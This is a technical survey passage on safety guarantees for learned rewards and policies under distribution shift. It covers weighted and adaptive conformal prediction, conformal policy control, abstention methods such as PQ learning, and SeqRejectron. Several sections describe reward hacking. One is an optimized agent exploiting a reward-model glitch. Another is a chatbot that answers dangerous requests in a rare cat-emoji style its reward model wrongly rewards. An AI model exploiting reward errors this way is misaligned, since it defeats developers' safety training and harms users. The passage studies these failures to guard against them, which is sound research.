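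For any one group size, the set consists of a single wrong answer with probability at most $\delta$. But the method picks the group size by looking at the answers, and over five sizes the bound rises to $5\delta$, which is 60% for $\delta = 0.12$. Calibrating each size at $\delta/5$ would restore the bound of $\delta$. The experiments didn't do this, and they reused the same calibration questions as the model changed. Measured coverage was still close to the target, and the method used 49–70% fewer training answers than ordinary GRPO with about the same accuracy.

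If the new questions are within total variation distance $d$ of the calibration questions, coverage is at least $1-\delta-d-1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions. To test this, Fayyazi and colleagues trained and calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target of 88%. They then measured coverage on other sets of questions:

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Calculated lower bound | Measured coverage |
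|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage fell by 17.5 points between the first set and the last, so the model's thresholds carried over only in part. The lower bounds are not guarantees, because they rest on distances estimated from three features of the questions: how often the model solves them, how much its answers vary in length, and how many words they share with the calibration questions. The distance between such summaries can be smaller than the distance between the full questions, but never larger. Graduate-level science questions are easy to tell apart from school mathematics problems, so the true distance is probably close to 1, and at a distance of 1 the theorem gives no guarantee.

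These results also provide little evidence about new concepts. In all four sets, "correct" means matching an answer key, so the questions become harder but the definition of success stays the same. The CoinRun equivalent would be longer levels with more enemies and the coin still at the wall. For programming tasks, the method counts a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. A program that passes for the wrong reasons therefore counts as a success in both the calibration data and the coverage check, just as "reach the right-hand end" does in ordinary CoinRun levels.

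### When the judgment changes

Methods for covariate shift reweight old judgments, so they estimate how the old judges would have decided the new mix of cases. This is the wrong target if the correct judgment has changed. If a system records only whether a patient's heart has stopped, the spread of heart surgery makes stopped hearts a larger share of its records, and the weighted method gives more weight to old cases labeled "dead". Its sets for stopped hearts will still be {dead}, which is wrong for every patient in surgery. This can happen even when the ratio is exactly right, and the method will not return a trivial set.

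Barber and colleagues' bound allows for changed judgments, because it compares whole cases, including their answers. If designers reverse their verdicts on 3% of levels and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.03 and coverage falls by at most three percentage points. But detecting or measuring such a change requires new judgments. If the designers have never decided what they want in a situation, as with the yellow gem, there is no distribution of correct answers to compare with the old one.

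### Extrapolations within reach

These methods work best when a feature of the new setting was rare but not absent in the old one. Suppose the coin is displaced in 2% of old levels and in all new ones. Displaced-coin levels then have a ratio of 50 and ordinary levels a ratio of zero, so the weighted method in effect calibrates on displaced-coin levels alone. It needs nine of them for a 90% set, which means rating about 450 old levels.

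Guarantees can also cover modest changes in the coin's position. A method calibrated on levels with coins spread over the rightmost fifth could guarantee coverage for any mix of positions in that fifth, but not in the rest of the level. The agents trained on such levels still found coins everywhere, so a system without a guarantee won't necessarily fail.

Covering 50 displaced-coin levels at once requires 499 displaced-coin levels in the calibration data, instead of nine. Since 2% of old levels have a displaced coin, the designers would have to rate about 25,000 levels to get that many. They could get the same guarantee by building 499 displaced-coin levels from the same source as the new ones and rating only those, but they would have to realize beforehand that the coin might move.

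## Shifts caused by the agent's own optimization

An agent can cause a distribution shift even when its environment stays the same. Suppose designers rate the endings that an agent reaches under its current policy, and the agent uses those ratings to choose a better policy. The new policy reaches different endings, so a guarantee calibrated on the old endings may not hold for the new ones.

Optimization also steers the agent towards errors in the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward scores every ending of a game correctly except one, a glitch in which the character gets stuck inside a wall, and gives that one the highest score. If the old policy got stuck once in 1,000 runs, the learned reward was right on 99.9% of them. A policy that maximizes the learned reward gets stuck whenever it can, so the learned reward is wrong on almost every run.

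The same bias affects tests of the policies themselves. Suppose 20 candidate policies each break a rule in 12% of runs, and the designers will accept at most 10%. If they test each policy on 100 separate runs, each policy has about a one-in-three chance of breaking the rule in ten runs or fewer. At least one of the 20 will almost certainly pass, although all of them break the rule too often.

Shifts caused by the agent's own optimization are a danger to systems that optimize a single learned reward or rely on conformal sets, but a change of policy cannot remove $R^*$ from a set of complete reward functions built from past data.

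### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows when a small training error guarantees that an agent optimizing the learned reward ends up with a good policy. Lukas (2025), a co-author, summarizes the paper in a forum post.

Let $D$ be the distribution of situation–action pairs in the training data. A reward model $\hat R$ passes the error test if its average error under $D$, as a fraction of the range of $R^*$, is at most $\epsilon$. The agent then adopts a policy that is optimal under $\hat R$. The policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies, so it ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. $D$ is safe if every reward model that passes the test leads to regret below a chosen limit $L$. A single passing reward model that leads to regret of $L$ or more makes $D$ unsafe, however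 unlikely training is to produce it.

If $D$ gives every pair some probability, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes it safe. The condition

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R^*}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

is sufficient, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the range of $J$ is the gap between the best and worst policies' values. The paper shows that this threshold is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the best possible. Since $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $J$ cannot exceed the range of $R^*$, the threshold is at most $L/\sqrt 2$ times the probability of the rarest pair. With 10,000 pairs and $L = 0.1$, the average error has to be below about seven millionths of the reward range, even if the data cover all pairs equally.

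For a fixed $\epsilon$, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and $D$ gives a total probability below $\epsilon$ to the state-action pairs it visits. Consider a reward model that gives those pairs the maximum reward and equals $R^*$ everywhere else. Its error is at most the full reward range and occurs with probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$, so the model passes the test. The bad policy is optimal under this model because it collects the maximum reward at every step.

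Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that developers train to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If one training answer in 10,000 has this style and the reward model wrongly gives it the highest reward, the average error rises by at most 0.0001 of the reward range. The optimized chatbot can then answer every dangerous request in that style.

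Sometimes no training distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 bad policies and no two of them ever visit the same pair. Under any training distribution, the probabilities of the pairs they visit add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's pairs have a total probability of 1% or less. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the construction above therefore applies to at least one bad policy, whichever training distribution is used.

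The paper also gives an exact test for safety, in the form of a set of linear constraints on $D$. Computing these constraints requires the true reward function, which is unknown when the reward has to be learned.

Applying the worst-case rule to all reward models that pass the error test would avoid this problem, because $R^*$ passes too. But it would make the agent very cautious about rare actions, since for each rare action, some passing model gives a very low score.

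### Penalties for straying

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to a reference policy. The optimized policy is then better than the reference if the data cover every pair, the error is small enough, and the reference was not already optimal for the penalized objective.

Even with the penalty, a fixed error level does not guarantee safety. If a deterministic policy is the worst possible under $R^*$, any distribution that gives its pairs a total probability of at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$ is still unsafe, where $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the penalty, among other things. The bad behaviour only has to be rarer in the data than it would without the penalty.

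Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\hat R/\lambda}$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, all ordinary answers score 0, and the reference policy gives one harmful answer with probability one in a million. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer 18.4, the optimized policy gives it about 99% of the time, because $10^{-6} \times e^{18.4} \approx 98$. Yet the average error under the reference policy is only 0.0000184, and a labeller comparing pairs of its answers would see the harmful one in about two pairs per million. The error needed to produce this effect grows only logarithmically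 as the harmful answer becomes rarer.

The paper proves more generally that data sampled from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. Lukas expects language models to meet this condition, since they give most possible answers a tiny probability.

These results describe the worst reward model that could pass the test. Neural networks often do better than such analyses suggest, and Lukas calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are too immature for high-stakes use. The results don't show how many failures seen in practice have this cause.

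### A reward that trains one agent but not the next

Earlier experiments had shown that a learned reward can work for training one agent and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a "sampler" agent alongside a reward model, which learned from comparisons of clips of the sampler's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a "relearner" agent from scratch. A hidden true reward generated the comparisons, so they could measure each agent's performance against it.

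One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running task common in robotics research. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each result. With more training, the sampler earned more true reward, but the relearners earned less.

In one run with eight million steps of sampler training, nearly all the clips in the comparison data showed high-reward behaviour, while a run with one million steps had a wider mix. McKinney and colleagues suggest that mostly high-reward data teaches the reward model to make fine distinctions between good behaviours, but gives it little information about the bad behaviour a new agent starts with. They didn't test this explanation directly, and longer sampler training did not make relearning much worse in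 their small grid-like tasks.

In one of those smaller tasks, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. Samplers rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the reward outside it, and single networks sometimes scored outside states higher than any inside. Some relearners trained on those networks earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging helped because the falsely high scores differed between networks, so it does not protect against errors that all the networks share.

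These environments and rewards are simple, and later language-model systems differ from them in many ways. The experiments are still a useful warning about evaluation, because the sampler's good performance hid the reward model's errors, which lay in situations the sampler rarely visited.

### Weighting the agent's own choices

The original form of weighted conformal prediction does not allow for an agent that chooses new situations after learning from the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* removes this restriction in principle.

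The proof, like the earlier one, starts from an unordered set of cases that includes the new one. Each case's weight is the probability that it came last, given that set. For any joint distribution with a density $f$, this probability is the sum of $f$ over all orders in which that case comes last, divided by the sum over all orders. Conformal sets with these weights have the usual coverage, even if the data are not exchangeable.

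For example, an agent visits two levels, each of which is either ordinary or has a displaced coin. The first is equally likely to be either type. After an ordinary level, the agent picks a displaced one with probability 0.9, and after a displaced level it picks an ordinary one with probability 0.3. The order "ordinary, displaced" has probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and the reverse has $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. If the agent visited one level of each type, the displaced level came last with probability $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$, whereas standard conformal prediction would assume 0.5.

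The general formula is impractical because 99 calibration cases give $100!$ orders to consider, a number with 158 digits, and $f$ is usually unknown. Both problems ease when the agent causes the shift by choosing which situations to look at. If the correct judgment of each situation stays the same, the probabilities of the judgments contribute the same factor to every order, so they cancel. Only the agent's own selection probabilities remain, and the agent can look these up.

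The calculation still grows quickly. Starting from 32 independent cases, the exact weights for the fifth choice require about 52 million terms ($33 \times 34 \times 35 \times 36 \times 37$). Using only the two most recent choices cuts this to 1,332 terms but makes the weights approximate.

In simulated protein design, an algorithm repeatedly proposed proteins that it predicted would be fit. The new method kept coverage at the target over five rounds, while older conformal methods fell below it. With a neural network as the predictor, the new method kept coverage over ten rounds if it used the three or four latest choices, but some intervals were infinitely wide, which happens when the algorithm proposes a protein too unlike its data. The paper reports that limiting how far each proposal could move from the data kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

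These sets are valid for a policy whose choices follow a known rule. If the agent then uses the sets to pick among policies, its pick depends on the data in a way the weights do not account for.

### Limiting how far a policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. The designers need a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average loss they already accept, and an optimized policy $\pi_1$ that they have not tried. The loss might be 1 when an action breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The first round works as follows:

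1. Run $\pi_0$ and record its actions and their losses $\ell_i$.
2. For a limit $\beta$, define a capped policy by taking the smaller of $\pi_1(a \mid x)$ and $\beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for each action $a$ in context $x$, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Give each recorded action the weight $w_i$, its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under $\pi_0$.
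4. Estimate the capped policy's loss as
$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}},$$
where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight any action could have.
5. Start with a tiny $\beta$ and increase it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$. Deploy the policy with the last $\beta$ that passed.

When $\beta$ is tiny, every action hits the cap and the capped policy equals $\pi_0$, while a very large $\beta$ brings it close to $\pi_1$. In later rounds, the weights compare the capped policy with the mixture of all earlier policies. The term $w_{\max}B$ accounts for the worst possible next action.

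The direction of the search matters because the estimated loss can rise and fall as $\beta$ grows. Picking the largest $\beta$ that looks safe could mean picking one whose estimated loss is low by chance, as with the 20 policies above. An upward search accepts a limit only if every smaller one has also passed.

If the procedure returns $\hat\beta$, the average loss of the deployed policy satisfies

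$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon_s.$$

Here $\epsilon_s$ measures stability as the average relative change in $\hat\beta$ from leaving out one data point instead of another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon_s = 0.05$, the bound is 14.5%, so a design team that needs a bound of 10% has to set $\alpha$ below 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that $\pi_0$ meets the tolerance, that losses are bounded, that the policies can all take the same actions, and that at least the safest setting passes the test on the data. It requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments use approximations. The cap provides the smoothness required for the proof, since a 1% change in $\beta$ changes the capped probabilities by at most about 1%.

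Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. An artificial constraint ruled out some records. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method kept violations at the target and the model's error fell. On some datasets, the error was lower than without a limit.

In the second experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic problem that imitates protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control held the rate down, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control because they wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance of 0.6 suits a laboratory where a failed proposal wastes only a test tube, but few designers would accept it where failure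 means serious harm.

### An action nobody has tried

Suppose an agent can take one of three routes through a game level. The safe policy runs to the wall 90% of the time, detours past the coin 10% of the time, and never climbs through a gap in the ceiling. The optimized policy takes these routes 5%, 15% and 80% of the time, respectively, because its learned reward gives the gap a very high score.

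With $\beta = 2$, the smaller values in step 2 are 0.05, 0.15 and 0, which rescale to 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The agent now takes the detour much more often, but it never takes the gap, and it wouldn't for any larger $\beta$ because any multiple of zero is zero. The cap prevents a disaster if the gap is a glitch, but it also keeps the agent from ever finding the gap if it is a better route that the designers would welcome.

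The designers could have the safe policy go to the wall with probability 0.899, take the detour with probability 0.100 and take the gap with probability 0.001. If they record 89 runs to the wall and 10 detours, with no violations, the gap affects the calculation only through $w_{\max}$, because no recorded run used it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the search stops at $\beta \approx 2.2$, where the gap has a weight of about 11. The capped policy therefore takes the gap about 1.1% of the time.

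Taking the gap half the time would require a weight of 500 and about 4,500 recorded runs, even if none of them had violations. The safe policy would have used the gap in only four or five of those runs. So the agent can move towards a new action only as fast as the designers gather evidence about it, and someone first has to accept the risk of trying it.

### When other agents respond

An agent that knows its own action probabilities still doesn't know how other people will react to its actions. A driverless car that calibrates its safety margin while driving slowly will drive faster if the margin turns out to be small, and pedestrians will then behave differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) handles this by limiting how much a change of plan can affect pedestrians' behavior.

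Their car plans in episodes. In episode $j$ it follows plan $\pi_j$, records how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths, and computes a conformal threshold $q_j$ for these errors. The next plan will change the errors, so the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + c\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert.$$

The norm is the largest change in the car's controls at any moment. The constant $c$ bounds how far a pedestrian's path can move for each unit of that change. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over one episode's data, a plan that keeps this margin is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

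The inequality is circular because the next plan depends on the next margin. If changing the margin by one unit changes the controls by at most $L_U$, it changes the required margin by at most $\kappa = cL_U$. When $\kappa < 1$ and the errors are smaller than the current margin, the smallest margin guaranteed to satisfy the inequality is $(q_j + \kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$.

In a test with simulated drones, the initial margin was 8 metres, the first threshold was about 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6 \approx 3.82$ metres, and the margin later settled near 1 metre. The proof that margins converge requires $\kappa$ below one third, so it does not cover this test, where convergence was observed experimentally.

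The correction mattered more in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. Both versions of the method met the 90% target for keeping the pedestrian within the predicted region, and the margin settled near 0.78. Coverage dropped almost to zero in the early episodes when each recalibration left out the term for the change of plan. In the drone test, every method avoided collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the changes of plan.

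The guarantee also applies to only one episode at a time. With $\delta = 0.05$, the permitted failure probabilities over 20 episodes add up to 1, so there is no assurance that all 20 calibrations hold. The guarantee also requires someone to supply the sensitivity constant $c$, and a finite value may not exist. For example, a pedestrian who steps back suddenly when a car passes a certain speed has no finite sensitivity at that speed. $c$ can be estimated from data, but then the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

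Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the cycle of calibrating, driving and recalibrating until the threshold stops changing. They prove that this converges if each full cycle shrinks the differences between distributions. In a simulation with three vehicles, the target was for 10% of prediction errors to fall outside the region. Calibrating once left 40.4% outside, the repeated method left 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor in each cycle left 7.1%. When they ran the version without retraining beyond four cycles, the regions began to change again, so the point where it had seemed to settle was not stable.

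Reusing an old margin can cause the safety violation it was meant to prevent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system must keep a quantity $x$ at or above zero. The learned model predicts that a positive control $u$ raises $x$, but $x$ actually changes at the rate $-(1+x)u$. Under the calibration policy, $u$ is always negative, so $x$ always rises and every run is safe. The new controller uses the calibrated model error $r$ as its margin and requires $u \ge r$ when $x$ reaches zero, which pushes $x$ below zero.

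### What a cap does for candidate rewards

A cap on the policy can repair the link between low error and low regret. Suppose a candidate reward $R$ differs from $R^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ on average under the safe policy, and that the new policy makes no action more than $w$ times as likely as before. For a single decision in an environment that otherwise stays the same,

$$|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi, R^*)| \le w\,\epsilon,$$

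because each error can become at most $w$ times as frequent. In the uncapped chatbot example, the new policy made the harmful answer almost a million times as likely, so the bound was useless.

This also limits how much the worst-case rule can lose. With 95% confidence, the candidates that remain after 500 correct marks err on at most about 2% of training-like endings, so under a policy with $w = 11$ they err on at most about 22%. The worst-case rule then loses at most 0.22 of a success per run compared with the best policy within the cap, though policies outside the cap may do better.

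The caps multiply over a sequence of decisions. An agent that makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely can make a sequence of 50 actions up to 117 times as likely ($1.1^{50}$). To keep $w$ at or below 11 for the whole sequence, the agent can make each action at most about 1.05 times as likely.

The likelihood ratio can be computed because it contains only the agent's own probabilities, and nothing about how the designers would respond to a new situation. A sensitivity bound for rewards would have to limit how much the designers' judgment can change when the agent's behaviour changes. This is another form of the assumption about points per tile.

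Policy control also assumes that the distribution of contexts stays the same. Suppose an agent has always run to the right-hand wall, where the coins were, and someone moves the coins. If the agent keeps running right, every action is as likely as before, so all the weights equal 1. The estimated loss stays as low as it was on the old levels, even though the agent now misses most of the coins.

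## New labels, abstention and gradual extension

An agent's own action probabilities don't show that someone has moved the coins, so a guarantee that survives such a shift needs either new judgments from the designers or an agent that may decline to act. Both kinds of guarantee can hold under any shift, but they are weaker than a guarantee of containment.

### Adjusting the sets after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, changes its own error rate as answers arrive. It takes cases one at a time. For case $t$ it builds an ordinary conformal set with error rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$, then learns the correct answer and applies the update

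$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the error rate by 0.009, which tends to widen the next set, and a covered case raises it by 0.001. When $\alpha_t$ is zero or negative, the method returns the trivial set.

A trivial set cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $\tau$ cases gives $\alpha_{\tau+1} = \alpha + \gamma(\alpha\tau - \text{misses})$, and combining the two facts gives

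$$\frac{\text{misses}}{\tau} \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma\tau}.$$

With the values above and 1,000 cases, the bound on the miss rate is $0.1 + 0.11/10$, or 11.1%. Fang adapts this one-sided bound from Gibbs and Candès. Their two-sided version also limits how rarely the sets miss, and its upper limit here would be 19.1%. Both bounds hold with certainty for every sequence of cases, even one an adversary picks.

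All the misses may fall on the novel cases. Suppose every tenth level has a displaced coin, and the sets miss those levels and cover all the others. The nine covered levels raise the error rate by 0.009 in total and the miss lowers it by 0.009, so the error rate returns to its starting value after every ten levels. Coverage is exactly 90% overall and zero on displaced-coin levels.

If the coin is displaced in every level from now on, the method can stay within its bound without ever returning an informative set that is right. Suppose the classifier still labels a run ending at the right-hand wall a success with high confidence, and the calibration set consists of several thousand old levels and stays fixed. The sets miss 12 times in a row before the error rate drops below zero. The method then returns nine trivial sets, followed by {success}, which misses, and repeats this cycle. Over 1,000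 levels it misses 110 times and returns 890 trivial sets. Doing better would require retraining the classifier on the new answers.

### A limit on the true miss rate

The 11.1% counts only misses that happened, so a set that had an even chance of missing and got lucky counts as a success. Fang's own method controls $\nu_t$, the probability that set $t$ misses given everything seen before it:

$$\Pr\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\nu_t \le \alpha \text{ for every } \tau\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

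$Z_t$ equals $\nu_t$ on average, whatever process produces the data. The running total of their differences is therefore a martingale, like the quantity behind the posterior floor, and one can compute a margin that covers the gap between the two totals at all times simultaneously. Fang's method adds this margin to the observed misses, sets aside a reserve for misses that occur before it adapts, and returns the trivial set whenever one more miss would push the total over the limit.

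Any method with this guarantee almost always has to return trivial sets until time $1/\alpha$. Fang's method does so for longer because it must also allow for the margin. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, it returns trivial sets for the first 82 cases under one choice of margin and the first 309 under another.

Fang simulated 500 series of 10,000 cases, each with two abrupt shifts. With ordinary conformal sets, the true running average error exceeded the 5% target in every series and reached about 8% after the shifts. With adaptive conformal inference, it exceeded the target in almost every series, and with Fang's method it did so in none.

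An average error rate is a poor guarantee for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes, though it suits a forecaster who can make up for a bad day. Over 10,000 cases, a 5% average allows 500 misses, even if every one of them was certain in advance. Each miss moves the average by only 0.0001, even if it destroys something irreplaceable. Adaptive conformal inference also narrows the sets after a clean record, because each covered case raises the error rate it allows on the next one. A long run of familiar situations therefore makes the agent less cautious when it meets a novel one.

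Averaging over only recent cases doesn't fix this. Fang proves a version for rolling windows, but if the window's length is fixed, the margin eventually outgrows the allowance and the method returns trivial sets at least 95% of the time. Fang's earlier result on unannounced shifts implies that controlling every case is impossible with bounded sets.

### Refusing unfamiliar cases

A method that may refuse to judge a case can keep its errors rare even when every case is new. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$. It returns a classifier and a set of situations that it is willing to classify. For any $P$ and $Q$, and any true rule in the class, PQ learning requires that

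$$\Pr\big(\text{share of } P \text{ refused} + \text{share of } Q \text{ misclassified} \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labelled examples.
2. Look for another candidate that agrees with $h$ on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled new ones.
3. Refuse every situation on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such candidate is left.

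In CoinRun, $h$ might be "reach the right-hand end". "Reach the coin" agrees with $h$ on every training level but disagrees on many of the new pictures, so the algorithm abstains on runs that end at the wall without the coin. The true rule also fits the labels, so it is eligible in step 2. When the search ends, the true rule can therefore disagree with $h$ on only a few of the new situations that the algorithm still accepts.

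The unlabelled examples are essential. If $h$ is wrong about one rare kind of ending, the training data may not reveal the error, and the new setting may consist almost entirely of such endings. The unlabelled examples reveal that these endings are now common, even though nobody has judged them. In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the new data. A variant of the algorithm kept high accuracy and abstained on most of the capitals.

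The definition limits refusals only on familiar cases because no limit on new ones is possible in general. The share of $Q$ refused is at most the share of $P$ refused plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ have no situations in common, that distance is 1, and the learner may refuse every case from $Q$.

### The price of refusing

Refusing whenever any two surviving candidates disagree can mean refusing every case, even without a shift, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Suppose the candidates are the true rule and, for each possible level, a copy of that rule with the verdict reversed in that level alone. Labels on 500 levels rule out only the 500 copies reversed in those levels, so every new level still has a surviving copy that disagrees with the true rule about it.

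Kalai and Kanade instead give each refusal a fixed penalty $c$ and each mistake a penalty of 1, and choose the refusals that minimize the worst average penalty over all surviving candidates. This applies the worst-case rule to the decision whether to judge. In the example, with 500 new levels, judging every level gives an average penalty of at most $1/500$ under any candidate, and refusing every level gives $c$. The method therefore judges them all unless $c$ is close to 0.

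With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, their expected cost is at most

$$c\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. For $c = 0.1$, a distance of 0.5, $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.08, again as an average.

Both results assume realizability. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, bound what happens without it. Take the candidate with the smallest combined error in the two settings, and let $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ be its error in each. Let $e$ be the lowest training error of any candidate and $\eta$ the share of familiar cases that the learner may refuse. The share of new cases that the learner accepts and misjudges is then at most about

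$$\lambda_{\text{test}} + \frac{\lambda_{\text{train}} + e}{\eta}.$$

If both training errors are 1% and $\eta$ is 5%, the second term alone is 40%. The first term is a bigger problem for reward learning. When the class contains "reach the right-hand end" and no coin reward, the training errors are zero, but $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ is 1 on runs that reach the wall without the coin, so the bound does not rule out a mistake on every one of them. Computing $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ also requires labels from the new setting.

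PQ learning can also be computationally hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that when the training distribution can be anything, it is as hard as a long-standing problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable, even for rules that only require several features to be present together. Their algorithm is efficient for several classes of rules when the training distribution has a known, convenient form, such as the uniform distribution.

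### Stopping partway through a task

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to sequential decisions, where each decision affects which situations come next. Their learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment. In a test environment with different dynamics, it sees only the situations that the same expert encounters. They compare this to a self-driving car that learns from a fleet with full sensors and then moves to cities where only dashcam footage is available.

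The learner returns a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment and should cost little more than the expert, up to the point where it stops, in the test environment. For experts who never randomize, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, has these steps:

1. Keep every policy in the class that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and pick any of them as the base policy.
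2. Using the test trajectories, choose a small set of other surviving policies as validators.
3. Follow the base policy for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

At least one validator must raise the alarm, by disagreeing with the base policy, no later than the expert's policy would, and the learner doesn't know which surviving policy is the expert's. The solution uses the rank argument behind conformal prediction. Suppose 19 validators and one challenger are drawn from the same distribution over surviving policies. By symmetry, the challenger has at most a 5% chance, on any trajectory, of disagreeing with the base policy before any validator does. A standard theorem on zero-sum games then gives a single way of drawing validators that works against every challenger, including the expert's policy. The number of validators needed depends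 only on the tolerated rate of late alarms, not on the length of the task or the number of policies.

Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies in the class, $\eta$ the tolerance for late alarms and $C_{\max}$ the largest possible cost of one run. Define

$$Z = \big(\lceil \log_2(5/\delta)\rceil \lceil 2/\eta\rceil + 1\big)\ln|\Pi| + \ln(5/\delta).$$

With $m$ training demonstrations and $n$ test trajectories, and leaving out a small computational error, Goel and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

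$$\text{stopping rate in training} \le \frac{2Z}{m}, \qquad \text{extra cost in test} \le C_{\max}\Big(\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}} + \frac{3Z}{n}\Big).$$

For 1,000 policies, $\delta = \eta = 0.05$ and 100,000 trajectories of each kind, $Z$ is about 1,946. The policy stops in at most 3.9% of training runs, and its extra cost in the test environment is at most about 15% of the maximum. These guarantees are modest for such large samples, but the task's length affects them only through $C_{\max}$ and the size of the policy class. If Rejectron were run separately at each step, the errors from all the steps would add up, and the number of samples needed would grow with the square of the task's length.

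Stopping is harmless only if someone can take over, so Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert finishes the run, and they count the cost of the whole run. A low cost then means that the learner has not steered into a state from which even the expert can't recover. Learning from an expert who randomizes takes more data, because two policies can differ slightly at every step without any single difference standing out. In that case the learner stops when the accumulated difference passes a threshold.

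The guarantee weakens if no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at some point in a run, measured in the environment where this is more likely. The stopping rate and extra cost grow like $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so a 1% mismatch can contribute errors on the order of 10%.

The experiment used a simulated lunar lander with 30 trajectories of each kind and three validators. The training environment had no wind, and the test environment had a steady sideways wind and stronger initial pushes. The researchers varied the threshold over 20 trials. As they raised it, handovers soon fell to almost none in training but declined much more slowly in the wind, so over a range of thresholds the lander still stopped often in the wind but seldom in training. The researchers chose the validators by a shortcut, so the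 theorem doesn't cover this test.

The method needs test trajectories, which limits its use in new environments because the expert must already have performed the task there. In CoinRun, these trajectories would show the expert going to the displaced coin. This is strong evidence about the reward, but SeqRejectron uses it only to choose validators.

### Acting where the surviving rewards agree

The same idea gives a rule for an agent with candidate reward functions. For each surviving candidate, the agent finds the actions that lose at most $\eta$ compared with the best available action, assuming ideal play afterwards. If some action qualifies under every surviving candidate, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it stops and hands over to a person.

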